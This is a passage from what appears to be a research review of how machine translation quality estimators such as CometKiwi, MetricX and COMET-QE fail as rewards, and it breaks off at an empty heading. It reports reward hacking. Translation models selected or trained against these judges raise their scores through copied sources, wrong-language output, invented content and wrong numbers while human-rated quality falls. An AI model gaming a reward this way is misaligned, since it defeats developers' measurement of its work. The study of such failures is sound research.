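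Research on hallucination detection supports this. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026), which describes a translation system with automatic checks, notes that outputs severely detached from the source can be detected by measuring either how much the source contributed to the translation model's output or how similar the source and output are in a multilingual encoder. Quality estimators such as CometKiwi are built on multilingual encoders, so they have access to something like the second signal. The paper also cites HalOmi, a dataset in which people marked hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions. Testing estimators on such data is fairer than testing them on random unrelated sentences, because the errors are ones that translation systems made naturally.

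Judges have more trouble with translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. CoDrift, a WMT25 challenge set by Tan and colleagues, tests for this with 3,326 items in three language pairs. A language model wrote the continuations, and the team controlled their length and how close they stayed to the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy (a judge trained like a reward model) often gave these translations high scores.

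That is recent evidence of a blind spot in judges that developers use as rewards. It shows that these judges often tolerate drift, but not that they prefer it, because the correct translation without the continuation might score at least as high. The contrast with detached outputs makes sense if the faithful opening has enough matching content to earn a good score and the continuation contains no visible mistakes.

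Some quality estimators may also miss invented content. Knowles and colleagues presented real Chinese text as the translation of an empty source, so nothing in the source supported any of it. The judge mr7.2.1 gave all of this text the lowest score. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a relative of COMET that also uses other systems' translations, gave higher scores to longer text. Some full passages scored near the middle of the range for real translations.

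Small invented details lowered scores very little in the older tests. DEMETR turns "Plants look their best when they are in a natural environment" into a claim about "Power plants", which is grammatical but has a different subject. For additions like this, Karpinska and colleagues report sensitivities of only 0.03 to 0.12, lower than several judges' sensitivity to a repeated word. Kanojia and colleagues inserted a random word into the Blackwood sentence, so that he denied any intention "to offend Buddhism party", and the score fell by 0.01.

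The severity of a hallucination is a poor guide to the risk it poses in training. Most current judges probably lower the score of a translation completely detached from its source, which is the most serious kind of hallucination. They are much more likely to miss less severe errors, such as an added word or a final sentence that drifts from the source.

### Untranslated copies and off-target output

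Kanojia and colleagues tested whether MonoTransQuest penalizes untranslated copies by replacing the English translation with the source text. The model gave the Russian original of the Blackwood sentence 0.83, the same score as the correct English translation. The other language pairs showed the same weakness.

Kanojia and colleagues attribute missed copies of the source text to the multilingual encoder, for which a copy is a perfect match. Their results for OpenKiwi support this explanation. It was a much weaker judge overall but detected copies well for Sinhala and Nepali. OpenKiwi used separate vocabularies for the source and target languages, so Sinhala text in place of English became a string of unknown words. The stronger judges lack this crude check because they use one vocabulary for all languages.

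Off-target translations, which are in neither the source language nor the requested one, raise the same difficulty. Knowles and colleagues tested the judges on 18 Japanese passages with Chinese as the target language. One candidate translation was entirely in English, and the other mixed Chinese and English and kept the full meaning.

| Judge | English scored higher | Mixed text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
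| CometKiwi | 17 | 1 |
| UvA-MT | 17 | 1 |
| MetricX-25 | 16 | 2 |
| Polycand-2 | 1 | 17 |
| mr7.2.1 | 0 | 18 |

CometKiwi and MetricX-25 usually scored text with no Chinese above text that was partly Chinese. The study classes MetricX-25 as reference-based, yet every baseline judge with a reference favored the partly Chinese text in all 18 cases. The two judges based on Gemma 3 prompts or probabilities had opposite preferences, so building a judge on a language model doesn't guarantee that it will rank such texts correctly.

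This comparison is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. Both candidates were flawed, and a reader might reasonably find clean English more useful than a mixture. The English text was also unusually fluent and accurate because it was the original from which translators had produced the Japanese and the Chinese. To show that judges prefer wrong-language output, a test would have to compare it with a correct Chinese translation. The result does show that these judges give little weight to the requested language. Knowles and colleagues note that ACES had already found this problem to be worse for reference-free judges.

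Quality estimators have even more trouble with closely related languages and dialects. At WMT25, many outputs for Egyptian Arabic were in the wrong dialect, and raters marked whole passages as errors. Lavie and colleagues measured how closely the errors marked by automatic systems matched the passages marked by a human rater. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human scored 79%, while the best system, OpenAI's o3 with a prompt, scored 19%.

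Policies trained on a QE reward have learned to copy the source and produce off-target output. This is stronger evidence than any of these tests that QE favors those errors, because training moved the policies toward outputs that raised the reward.

### Wrong names, numbers and negation

Replacing a name or number changes one or two words and leaves the sentence fluent, so a judge has to compare that detail with the source to catch the error. DEMETR uses plausible replacements, such as changing the talk show host Stephen Colbert to John Oliver, another host, and keeping altered percentages between 0 and 100.

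COMET-QE had a low pass rate for wrong numbers. In DEMETR, every judge except COMET-QE barely reacted to them, with sensitivities from 0.004 to 0.07. Many of those judges had a reference containing the right number, so the lack of a reference doesn't fully explain the weakness. A judge that encodes a sentence as a vector may retain little of the difference between 1979 and 1997. Amrhein and Sennrich found the same weakness in COMET by searching for the translations it scored highest.

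Negation is a different case because one short word reverses the claim. Kanojia and colleagues removed words such as "no" and "not" and found that quality scores fell, on average, about as much as they did for harmless edits. Replacing words with their opposites had a similarly small effect. The Nepali results went slightly the other way, but only four of the Nepali sentences contained a negation. Machine translation systems seldom drop a negation, as Kanojia and colleagues point out, so a judge can fail this test completely and still correlate highly with human ratings.

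Meaning-altering edits lowered MonoTransQuest's scores on average. For Russian, the average fell from 0.81 to 0.66 after these edits and to 0.78 after harmless ones. The 0.66 average hides the fact that some kinds of damage barely lowered the score, because others lowered it a lot.

GAMBIT+, another WMT25 challenge set, tests current judges for gender bias across 33 language pairs. Its source texts mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical. Both translations are acceptable, so an unbiased judge should score them about equally. Lavie and colleagues report significant score differences for every judge in the analysis, but the average gap, on a normalized scale, was over 100% for UvA-MT and under 4% for the Polycand judges.

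When the source didn't specify a gender, most judges favored the masculine translation, except for jobs such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning. Both translations are correct in that case, so the preference alone isn't a missed error. But when the source does specify a gender, the same preference could raise the score of a translation that gets it wrong. COMET-QE had a low pass rate on that kind of error in DEMETR.

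Newer judges may do better on names, numbers and negation, in part because developers now train some of them on synthetic errors, as in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Geng, Lai and colleagues, 2025). A language model can also explicitly compare two numbers if prompted to. But the WMT25 results on marking errors give some reason for caution. Averaged over the language pairs, the o3 system scored 30% at matching the human marks, the highest of any entry, while a second human scored 72%.

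That measure covers all errors and requires the system to mark the right characters, so a judge could lower the score for a wrong name and still get no credit. The results show that asking a strong reasoning model to list the errors had not solved the problem by 2025, but not how often judges miss names. In a later prompt, Kim and colleagues warn the model that literal translations that "read fine" are the errors most often missed, and have it check accuracy separately from fluency.

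### Nonsense, and languages the judge barely knows

Quality estimators can misjudge even nonsense. Knowles and colleagues trained six Japanese-to-Chinese systems and saved them early in training, when their output ranged from unreadable to passable. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had some difficulty ranking the worst of them. UvA-MT scored the worst system, whose output was almost entirely meaningless, about as highly as good competition entries. A fluent modern policy rarely produces such text, but a policy that is just starting to learn a language might.

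For languages with little training data, quality estimators' scores may contain little information about translation quality. SSA-MTE, a WMT25 challenge set, compares judges' scores with 12,769 human ratings across 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most correlations were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa they were around 0.1. MetricX-25 was the strongest trained entry, but the simple metric chrF did about as well.

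A judge also needs to score good translations highly for its error penalties to mean much. Ibrahim and colleagues ran nine reference-free judges on professional translations in their 41,412 directions. With all scores on a 0-to-1 scale, MetricX-24 and a small Qwen3 model both averaged 0.62, CometKiwi 0.33 and xCOMET 0.32. If a correct translation scores only 0.33, a translation with an omission has little room to score lower, and random variation can easily put it ahead.

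Every translation in the test was good, so these averages don't show how well the judges detect errors. A judge that gave 1.0 to everything would come first. The judges' scales also differ, and a low average may partly reflect a strict scale. The result is still a useful warning about languages outside a judge's training, where Ibrahim and colleagues found lower scores. Telling good translations from bad ones has since become a separate task at WMT, which for 2026 invited challenge sets on detecting error-free segments as well as on scoring and marking errors.

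### Length bias

A judge that favors short or long translations changes the penalties for errors, even though length itself is not an error. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines length bias as the average difference between a judge's score and the true quality for texts of a given length. The paper's two tests for this bias gave different results.

One experiment used professional translations from English into ten languages to build passages of one to five consecutive segments. Each longer passage added the next segment to the previous passage. The scores should have stayed level because every segment was translated correctly, but all six judges scored the five-segment passages lower in every language. The table gives the range of the drops across the ten languages, on a 100-point scale where a minor error normally lowers the score by 4 points and a major error by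 20.

| Judge | Drop from one segment to five |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned to mark errors | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 1.8–8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 2.5–9.3 |
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 5.4–13.5 |

MetricX-24's largest drop, 8 points over four added segments, equals half a minor error per segment. A judge would produce similar drops if it could not distinguish flawless segments from flawed ones and scored them all at machine translation's usual error rate. Zhang and colleagues consider the drops too large to be explained by the few small flaws that longer texts might contain. Providing a reference reduced the bias but did not remove it.

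This penalty matters less for GRPO than the table suggests. In the experiment, the source and the translation got longer together, but GRPO compares translations of the same source, so a penalty on long sources affects the whole group equally and cancels out. The penalty does matter when a developer filters training data by score, because the filter will favor short translations over long, accurate ones.

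The other experiment is closer to the conditions a policy is trained under. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rephrase translations and paired a shorter version with a longer one for the same source. They kept 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased judge would favor the shorter version half the time.

| Judge | Shorter version favored, from English | Shorter version favored, into English |
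|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, chance could easily produce a deviation of two or three points. Only MetricX-24 from English and CometKiwi into English clearly favored short translations, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favored long ones. The averages also combine very different results across languages. CometKiwi favored the shorter version in 76% of pairs from Japanese into English but in only 42% from English into German.

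Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty on long passages to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. Larger versions of the model were no less biased toward short translations, so a lack of capacity isn't the cause. When they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors, the penalty shrank for passages longer than three segments. Its agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's.

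The length bias matters for omissions because leaving something out also shortens the translation. A judge that barely penalizes a missing phrase and slightly favors short outputs could give the translation a higher score for the omission. The experiment with equal-quality pairs doesn't test this, since both versions kept all the content. A judge that favors long outputs, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, could instead reward padding or invented detail.

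### The evidence for each error

The table separates results on older judges from results on judges tested in 2025 or later. The exception is the 2026 source-replacement test, which also included older models. "Weakly penalized" means the score falls, but by less than it does for trivial errors.

| Error | Judges from 2022 or earlier | Newer tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A missing word costs about as much as a harmless edit (Kanojia and colleagues) | Some judges give empty outputs middling or high scores (Knowles and colleagues) | Tolerated by older judges; possibly preferred where a judge favors short outputs |
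| Wholly detached output | COMET-QE at chance, PRISM-QE at 92% or better (Karpinska and colleagues) | xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 react strongly to an unrelated source (Gain and colleagues) | Mostly penalized |
| Fluent drift after a faithful start | n/a | CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often give high scores (Lavie and colleagues) | Often tolerated |
| Small invented detail | Sensitivity of 0.03 to 0.12 (Karpinska and colleagues) | n/a | Weakly penalized |
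| Untranslated copy | Same score as the correct translation in one example, and poor detection overall (Kanojia and colleagues) | n/a | Tolerated in tests, preferred in some training runs |
| Off-target output | Worse for reference-free judges in ACES (Knowles and colleagues) | CometKiwi scores English above mixed text in 17 of 18 cases (Knowles and colleagues) | Requested language often ignored; preference over a correct translation untested |
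| Wrong name | COMET-QE sensitivity of 0.16 (Karpinska and colleagues) | n/a | Weakly penalized |
| Wrong number | Low pass rate for COMET-QE (Karpinska and colleagues) | n/a | Close to tolerated |
| Lost or added negation | Losing "not" costs about as much as a harmless edit (Kanojia and colleagues) | n/a | Close to tolerated |
| Gender | Low pass rate for COMET-QE (Karpinska and colleagues) | Most judges favor masculine forms when both are correct (Lavie and colleagues) | Depends on the occupation and the judge |
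| Length, with equal quality | n/a | CometKiwi and MetricX-24 favor short outputs in one direction each, Gemini 2.5 Flash long ones in both (Zhang and colleagues) | A bias between correct outputs |

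## Which errors does a search for high scores find?

A search for high-scoring translations tests both whether a judge penalizes an error and whether a translation containing that error outscores competing translations. Planting an error in a translation tests only the first. Because the search leaves the translation model unchanged, it also separates the judge's weaknesses from anything the model might learn in training.

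### Choosing among candidates

The two common methods both start with n candidate translations sampled from a model. Reranking by a QE score returns the candidate with the highest f(x, y). Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, with the candidates as stand-in references, gives each candidate h the score

(1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, s), summed over every s in S

where S is the set of stand-in references and u is a metric such as COMET. The candidate with the highest average wins. The method relies on good translations resembling one another more than bad ones do. It is also expensive, because 128 candidates need 128 QE scores but about 16,000 pairwise comparisons.

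This example uses three candidates for the German sentence about the clinic in Graz, which admitted 14 patients. The scores are invented, and both the QE model and the similarity metric ignore numbers. Each candidate's average excludes its comparison with itself.

| Candidate | QE score | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The clinic in Graz admitted 14 patients on Monday; two stayed overnight. | 0.85 | n/a | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
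| B: On Monday, the clinic in Graz admitted 41 patients, and two of them stayed overnight. | 0.84 | 0.88 | n/a | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| C: On Monday, the Graz clinic took in 14 patients, and two of them stayed the night. | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 | n/a | 0.83 |

MBR decoding picks B, the only candidate with the wrong number, because its wording lies between the other two. If the metric subtracted 0.10 whenever two candidates had different numbers, the averages would be 0.79 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.78 for C, and A would win. QE reranking picks A, but only by luck, because A's lead of 0.01 comes from its wording.

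### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran this kind of search with COMET, translating between German and English. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence and used them as both candidates and stand-in references. COMET is a reference-based judge, so their results are only indirect evidence about reference-free judges.

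In one case, COMET selected a translation in which a musician named Green left his band in 1980, though the source gives the year as 1970. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such choices, even though most of the samples had the right number. They then checked the numbers across about 2,000 sentences and removed false alarms by hand. The share of wrong numbers was 4.4% when BLEU, a simple word-overlap metric, selected the translations, and 4.6% with chrF++. It was 7.2% with a COMET model trained on DA ratings and 16.6% with a later COMET model trained on MQM ratings.

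Names showed a similar but less consistent pattern. For English to German, translations selected by either COMET model matched the reference's personal names less often than those selected by chrF++ or BLEU. For German to English, the older COMET model did about as well as BLEU.

These rates are consistent with COMET letting through wrong numbers that BLEU and chrF++ filter out, but they don't show that COMET scores wrong numbers higher than correct ones. A judge that ignored numbers completely would select wrong ones about as often as they occur in the samples, and random samples contain more mistakes than a model's most probable translation does.

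Amrhein and Sennrich measured the tolerance directly by changing one detail of a good translation while keeping the 100 stand-in references fixed. They repeated the test with two human translations as the references, in case poor stand-ins were causing the tolerance. The table shows the average fall in the older COMET model's score.

| Detail changed | Sampled translations as references | Human translations as references |
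|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

Better references made COMET more sensitive to all the edits, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. Most of the edits altered a single character, which turns a noun into a misspelling but leaves a number looking normal. Spelling can't explain the whole gap, though, because with sampled references, swapping a whole noun for another lowered the German-to-English score by 0.320, compared with 0.064 for swapping a whole number. On DEMETR, the set of damaged translations described earlier, COMET-QE also showed low sensitivity to names.

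An earlier WMT test was more reassuring, as COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. The two findings can both be true, since a small penalty for wrong numbers can decide between two otherwise equal translations but not among 100 differently worded samples.

The same test shows that this search is unlikely to return untranslated copies of the source or unrelated sentences. A copy lowered COMET's score by 0.59 in one translation direction and 1.45 in the other, and an unrelated sentence lowered it by even more. Some older reference-free judges missed these errors, but COMET could compare the copy with text in the target language.

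Amrhein and Sennrich also retrained COMET on roughly 640,000 ordinary examples plus about 61,000 examples of damaged numbers and names. The new model's selections contained fewer mismatches, but it still did worse than BLEU or chrF++ on numbers in English to German. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the multilingual encoder represents different numbers, and different rare names, so similarly that later training can't separate them.

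### What human raters make of the winners

Those error counts cover only numbers and names. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had people rate whole translations. They sampled 128 translations per source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected among them in different ways, and had raters mark MQM errors for 400 texts in each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step and uses no judge. Lower MQM scores are better.

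| Method of selection | All errors | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reranking by MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE to pick 32, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble of varied metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Reranking with MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, produced significantly worse translations than using no judge. Yet the average MetricX-QE error score, measured over a wider set of 14 language pairs, fell by 70%, from 1.16 to 0.35. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL also gave the selected translations better scores than those from greedy decoding. In English to German, reranking with a large version of CometKiwi raised the human error score from 2.22 to 2.96.

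Searching for high scores mostly harmed accuracy. In a Chinese example, an online seller says that an order has not gone out yet and will ship in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". The translation reads naturally, but the rater gave it 10 points of accuracy errors.

Kovacs and colleagues point out that MetricX compares the candidate only with the stand-in references, not with the source, so an invented detail that appears in many samples can raise the candidate's score. That explanation can't apply to MetricX-QE, which takes the source as input. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came largely from fluency and style, where greedy decoding from a modern model leaves little to improve.

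The ensemble ranks all 128 candidates under each metric and returns the one with the best average rank. It clearly beat greedy decoding, presumably because a translation that exploits one metric's flaw tends to rank lower under others. In the Chinese example, CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy translation. The variety of metrics seems to matter more than their number, since combining MetricX with its own reference-free version gave no improvement over greedy decoding. Ensembles might not work as training rewards, though, because a policy can adapt to them.

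These ratings cover one translation model, with one rater per translation. They are still the most direct evidence that choosing among ordinary samples, without any training, can raise a judge's score while lowering quality.

### When a second metric shares the flaw

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* why checking the result with a metric not used in the selection often fails as a safeguard. They use the term "metric interference" for any case where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to measure its quality.

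In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter translation model called Tower-v2 produced 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence. MBR decoding with COMET-22 raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and the CometKiwi score from 81.2 to 82.0, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, while COMET rose and chrF fell for about a third. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. A gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the system 95% of the time, according to a published conversion between score differences and human preferences.

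A fall in chrF alone isn't strong evidence of worse quality, because chrF penalizes any wording that departs from the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared COMET with human scores from WMT24 and found the same kind of distortion. They also tested language-model judges. When they used Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading, to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET and chrF scores fell.

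Switching to another metric after selection helped little. In comparisons between Tower-v2 with COMET-based selection and other WMT24 systems, COMET's agreement with human rankings was 0.828, despite its bias. MetricX and CometKiwi each reached 0.822, and chrF only 0.596. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses other metrics' scores to predict what COMET would have scored. The correction is learned from translations that COMET did not help select. Among the strongest systems, it raised agreement only from 0.678 to 0.685.

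Judges did less harm when they were used more lightly, to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues used CometKiwi to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and the model trained on them beat one trained on random examples on every metric, including chrF. Each filtering metric still tended to give higher scores to the model trained on the examples it had selected.

### Metric-tuned systems in competition

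At WMT24, Tower-v2 with COMET-based selection came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but human raters didn't confirm that sweep.

A larger gap appeared a year later. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the automatic rankings put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using xCOMET-XXL and a grading prompt called GEMBA as rewards. Three of the five judges used for most of the automatic rankings were closely related to those rewards: a smaller xCOMET model, and GEMBA run on two other language models.

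Human raters put the system in a tie for first in only two language pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. It came second in English to Russian and English to Czech, but between 8th and 12th in English to Japanese. The organizers suggest that the training rewards may have caused the gap, and note similar drops for other entries, at least some of which also used metrics in training or reranking. The size of the effect is unknown because there is no version of the same system trained on other rewards for comparison.

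The most extreme case was Egyptian Arabic, where human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT, the top system in the automatic ranking, 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Many systems had used the wrong dialect, Modern Standard Arabic, and the organizers expect quality estimators to overlook that error. Some of the low-scoring systems were general language models, so a system can make this error without being tuned to a metric. The rankings show that the judges failed to penalize the error, so a search using those judges would do little to avoid it.

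Developers have since begun changing both the judge and how they use it. In their report on Cohere's translation model, Kocmi and colleagues replaced xCOMET and MetricX for evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol, used without references, because neither metric tracks human ratings well any more. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and vote for the better one. On WMT25 data, this did clearly better than picking the candidate with the highest individual score. Comparing two translations side by side may help the judge detect a changed detail, but the method still searches for whatever the judge prefers.

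*In the Blind* (2026), which describes a set of machine-made reference translations, reports that annotators in the WMT26 human evaluation marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems. They recorded each error's severity but not its type. The data can therefore show whether metric-tuned systems do worse with human raters, but not which types of error, such as wrong names or omissions, are responsible.

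### Editing instead of choosing

All the searches so far choose among translations that a model produced, but *Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to rewrite them. For each of 150 Czech sentences, the algorithm started with 40 English translations, copied to make a population of 2,000. In each of 300 rounds, it favored the high-scoring translations, spliced pairs of them together, and randomly replaced, inserted or deleted words.

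One of the judges was a 2020 version of COMET-QE. Jon and Bojar checked the results with UniTE, a different team's metric that the search never used. Higher is better for all three scores in the table.

| Procedure | COMET-QE | UniTE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's most probable translation | 0.244 | 0.300 | 30.1 |
| Choosing among 40 candidates by COMET-QE | 0.384 | 0.327 | 29.5 |
| Editing with words from the candidates and a bilingual dictionary | 0.555 | 0.032 | 13.2 |
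| Editing with any English word | 0.551 | −0.326 | 16.7 |

Choosing among the candidates slightly improved quality as measured by UniTE. Editing raised the COMET-QE score much further but ruined the translations. In one example, the model's correct translation was "Model was killed by chef." Editing it with the full English word list produced "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which COMET-QE scored higher.

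Jon and Bojar found that COMET-QE favored irrelevant adjectives and names, gave high scores to very unusual words, and gave low scores to punctuation. They suggest that it may favor longer or more specific sentences. Nobody planted these preferred errors, and a researcher designing a test would be unlikely to think of one like adding "molluscan" to a sentence about a murder.

A reference offered some protection. When Jon and Bojar repeated the unrestricted search with COMET and gave it the human reference translations, UniTE's score fell for 57 of the 150 sentences, compared with 142 when they used COMET-QE. These counts include very small falls, and UniTE has flaws of its own, but neither easily explains so large a difference. Combining COMET-QE with COMET and BLEU also prevented the collapse. The edited translations then scored up to 0.395 on UniTE, higher than any chosen from the candidates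 without editing.

### What each kind of search can reach

Because choosing is limited to what the model already produces, it matters how often the model makes an error. If a model produces some output with probability p, the chance that it appears among n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An error with a probability of one in a thousand per sample has a 12% chance of appearing at least once among 128 samples. A sentence with a probability of one in a billion has a chance of about one in eight million, and the molluscan sentence is even less likely than that. The judge's preference for such a sentence does practically no harm in reranking because the sentence almost never comes up.

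Editing removes this limit. It can insert an odd word, keep it if the score rises, and build on it in later rounds, even if the translation model would be very unlikely to produce the resulting sentence. It also tries up to 600,000 translations, 2,000 in each of 300 rounds. The strangest errors therefore show more about the judge than about what a reranking system would return.

Of the errors in the earlier test sets, wrong numbers and names have the clearest evidence of surviving selection, though mainly with a reference-based judge. Fluent mistranslations survive selection by both reference-based and reference-free judges, as the human ratings of MetricX show. There is little evidence on negation. Amrhein and Sennrich mention some reversed meanings but didn't count them. None of these studies counted omissions separately, so it is unclear whether selection by score makes them more common.

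Untranslated copies look less dangerous here than the older tests suggested. In the WMT25 findings, Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi. Human references averaged 0.55 and copies of the source 0.23. Texts with a copied first half and a second half from the reference averaged 0.38, close to the 0.41 for the second half alone. Reranking with this judge should therefore seldom return a copy when a proper translation is among the candidates. But an average over many languages can hide the translation directions in which a judge gives copies high scores, and Liu and colleagues saw policies learn to copy in only some directions.

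## Which errors do translation models learn from a quality estimator?

A system that only chooses among a model's samples rarely returns an error that the model rarely makes. Training can make such errors more common, because each update changes what the model produces next. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that used a quality estimator's score as the only reward, since nothing else in the reward could explain why an error spread.

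### Best-of-8 fine-tuning in 12 settings

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, first fine-tuned the general language model LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B on ordinary translation data. They then ran repeated rounds of best-of-n fine-tuning on each model, with n = 8. Each round used 1,024 source sentences and sampled translations from the model produced by the previous round.

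Each run trained one model on four translation directions at once. The high-resource runs covered English–German and English–Chinese, both ways, and the low-resource runs covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech. The judges were UniTE without a reference and two versions of COMET-QE, one trained on DA ratings and one trained further on MQM ratings. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference.

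| Model and languages | Before QE training | COMET-QE (DA) | COMET-QE (MQM) | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 39.4 |

QE training raised BLEURT in eight of the 12 settings, by as much as 11 points, and most of these gains look real. Training LLaMA with the DA version of COMET-QE raised chrF for Czech to Ukrainian from 30.2 to 47.5. A model could hardly gain that much overlap with human references by exploiting the judge's errors. LLaMA's gain on low-resource languages with the MQM version is more doubtful, because BLEURT rose by 2.9 points while chrF fell by 0.9.

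The table probably makes the method look better than it is, because He and colleagues used separate development data to pick each model's best checkpoint. In two of the four settings with the DA version of COMET-QE, BLEURT scores on that data rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The scores fell from the start in a third setting and never fell in the fourth. Some of the gains therefore depended on stopping training in time, and a developer needs reference translations or human evaluators to know when to stop.

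### The errors behind the fall

He and colleagues read the outputs to find out what the judge was rewarding. One source text was a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The DA version of COMET-QE scored three outputs as follows.

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct English translation | 2.84 |
| The same translation, followed by five invented rules such as never drinking alone | 5.60 |
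| German translation | 4.58 |

In this case, the judge scored both flawed outputs higher than the correct one. He et al. classify the longer output as a length error, but it is also a hallucination, since the source contains none of the five rules.

Most of the flawed outputs had length errors or off-target errors. Length errors are translations that are too long or too short for their source, including ones that repeat themselves. He and colleagues count copies of the source as off-target errors. Both types were uncommon in the early and middle stages of training but surged later.

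The count of length errors is a crude measure. He et al. counted an output as an error if its length ratio fell outside the range that covered the most frequent half of ratios in the original translation data. Many ordinary human translations would seem to fall outside that range too, so the late rise in the count is more informative than its level. The count also combines outputs that are too long with those that are too short, so it can't separate invented content from omissions.

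These two errors caused most of the worst damage. When He and colleagues penalized them, the low-resource NLLB run with the DA judge ended with a BLEURT score of 65.9 instead of 41.4. With UniTE as the judge, NLLB failed to improve on the high-resource languages even with the penalty. He and colleagues suspect this was due to errors unrelated to length or language, which they did not identify.

The problem also appeared when He and colleagues tried minimum risk training, which learns from all the sampled translations in proportion to their scores instead of keeping only the best. With NLLB and the MQM version of COMET-QE on high-resource languages, the reward rose as quality fell. Best-of-8 fine-tuning had gained 7.7 BLEURT points in the same setting.

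### COMET rose while BLEURT fell

In the low-resource NLLB run with the DA judge, average BLEURT fell by 18 points, but COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. Because COMET is reference-based and was not the reward, a developer who checked only COMET would have concluded that training had worked.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
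| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

English to Ukrainian improved on every metric. In the other three directions, chrF fell to about 10, meaning the outputs shared little text with the references. He et al. found severe off-target errors in these outputs. COMET's average rose because Czech to Ukrainian gained 16.5 points, more than offsetting the falls in the two directions out of Ukrainian. Those falls were much smaller than BLEURT's losses of about 30 points.

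He et al. suggest that COMET missed the damage because it resembles COMET-QE and also scores off-target text too highly, and they add that most open judges are trained on the same WMT ratings. The UniTE run suggests that a metric can miss the damage even when the reward comes from a different family. In that run, the reward came from another team's judge, but COMET for Czech to Ukrainian still rose from 57.3 to 74.1 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 27.4. COMET may give too little weight to the language of the output, even when it has a reference in the right language.

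BLEURT was the better check in these runs, but it also has flaws. He et al. cite Yan et al., who saw flawed outputs spread in a similar way when they trained a model to raise its BLEURT score.

### Reinforcement learning on MetricX

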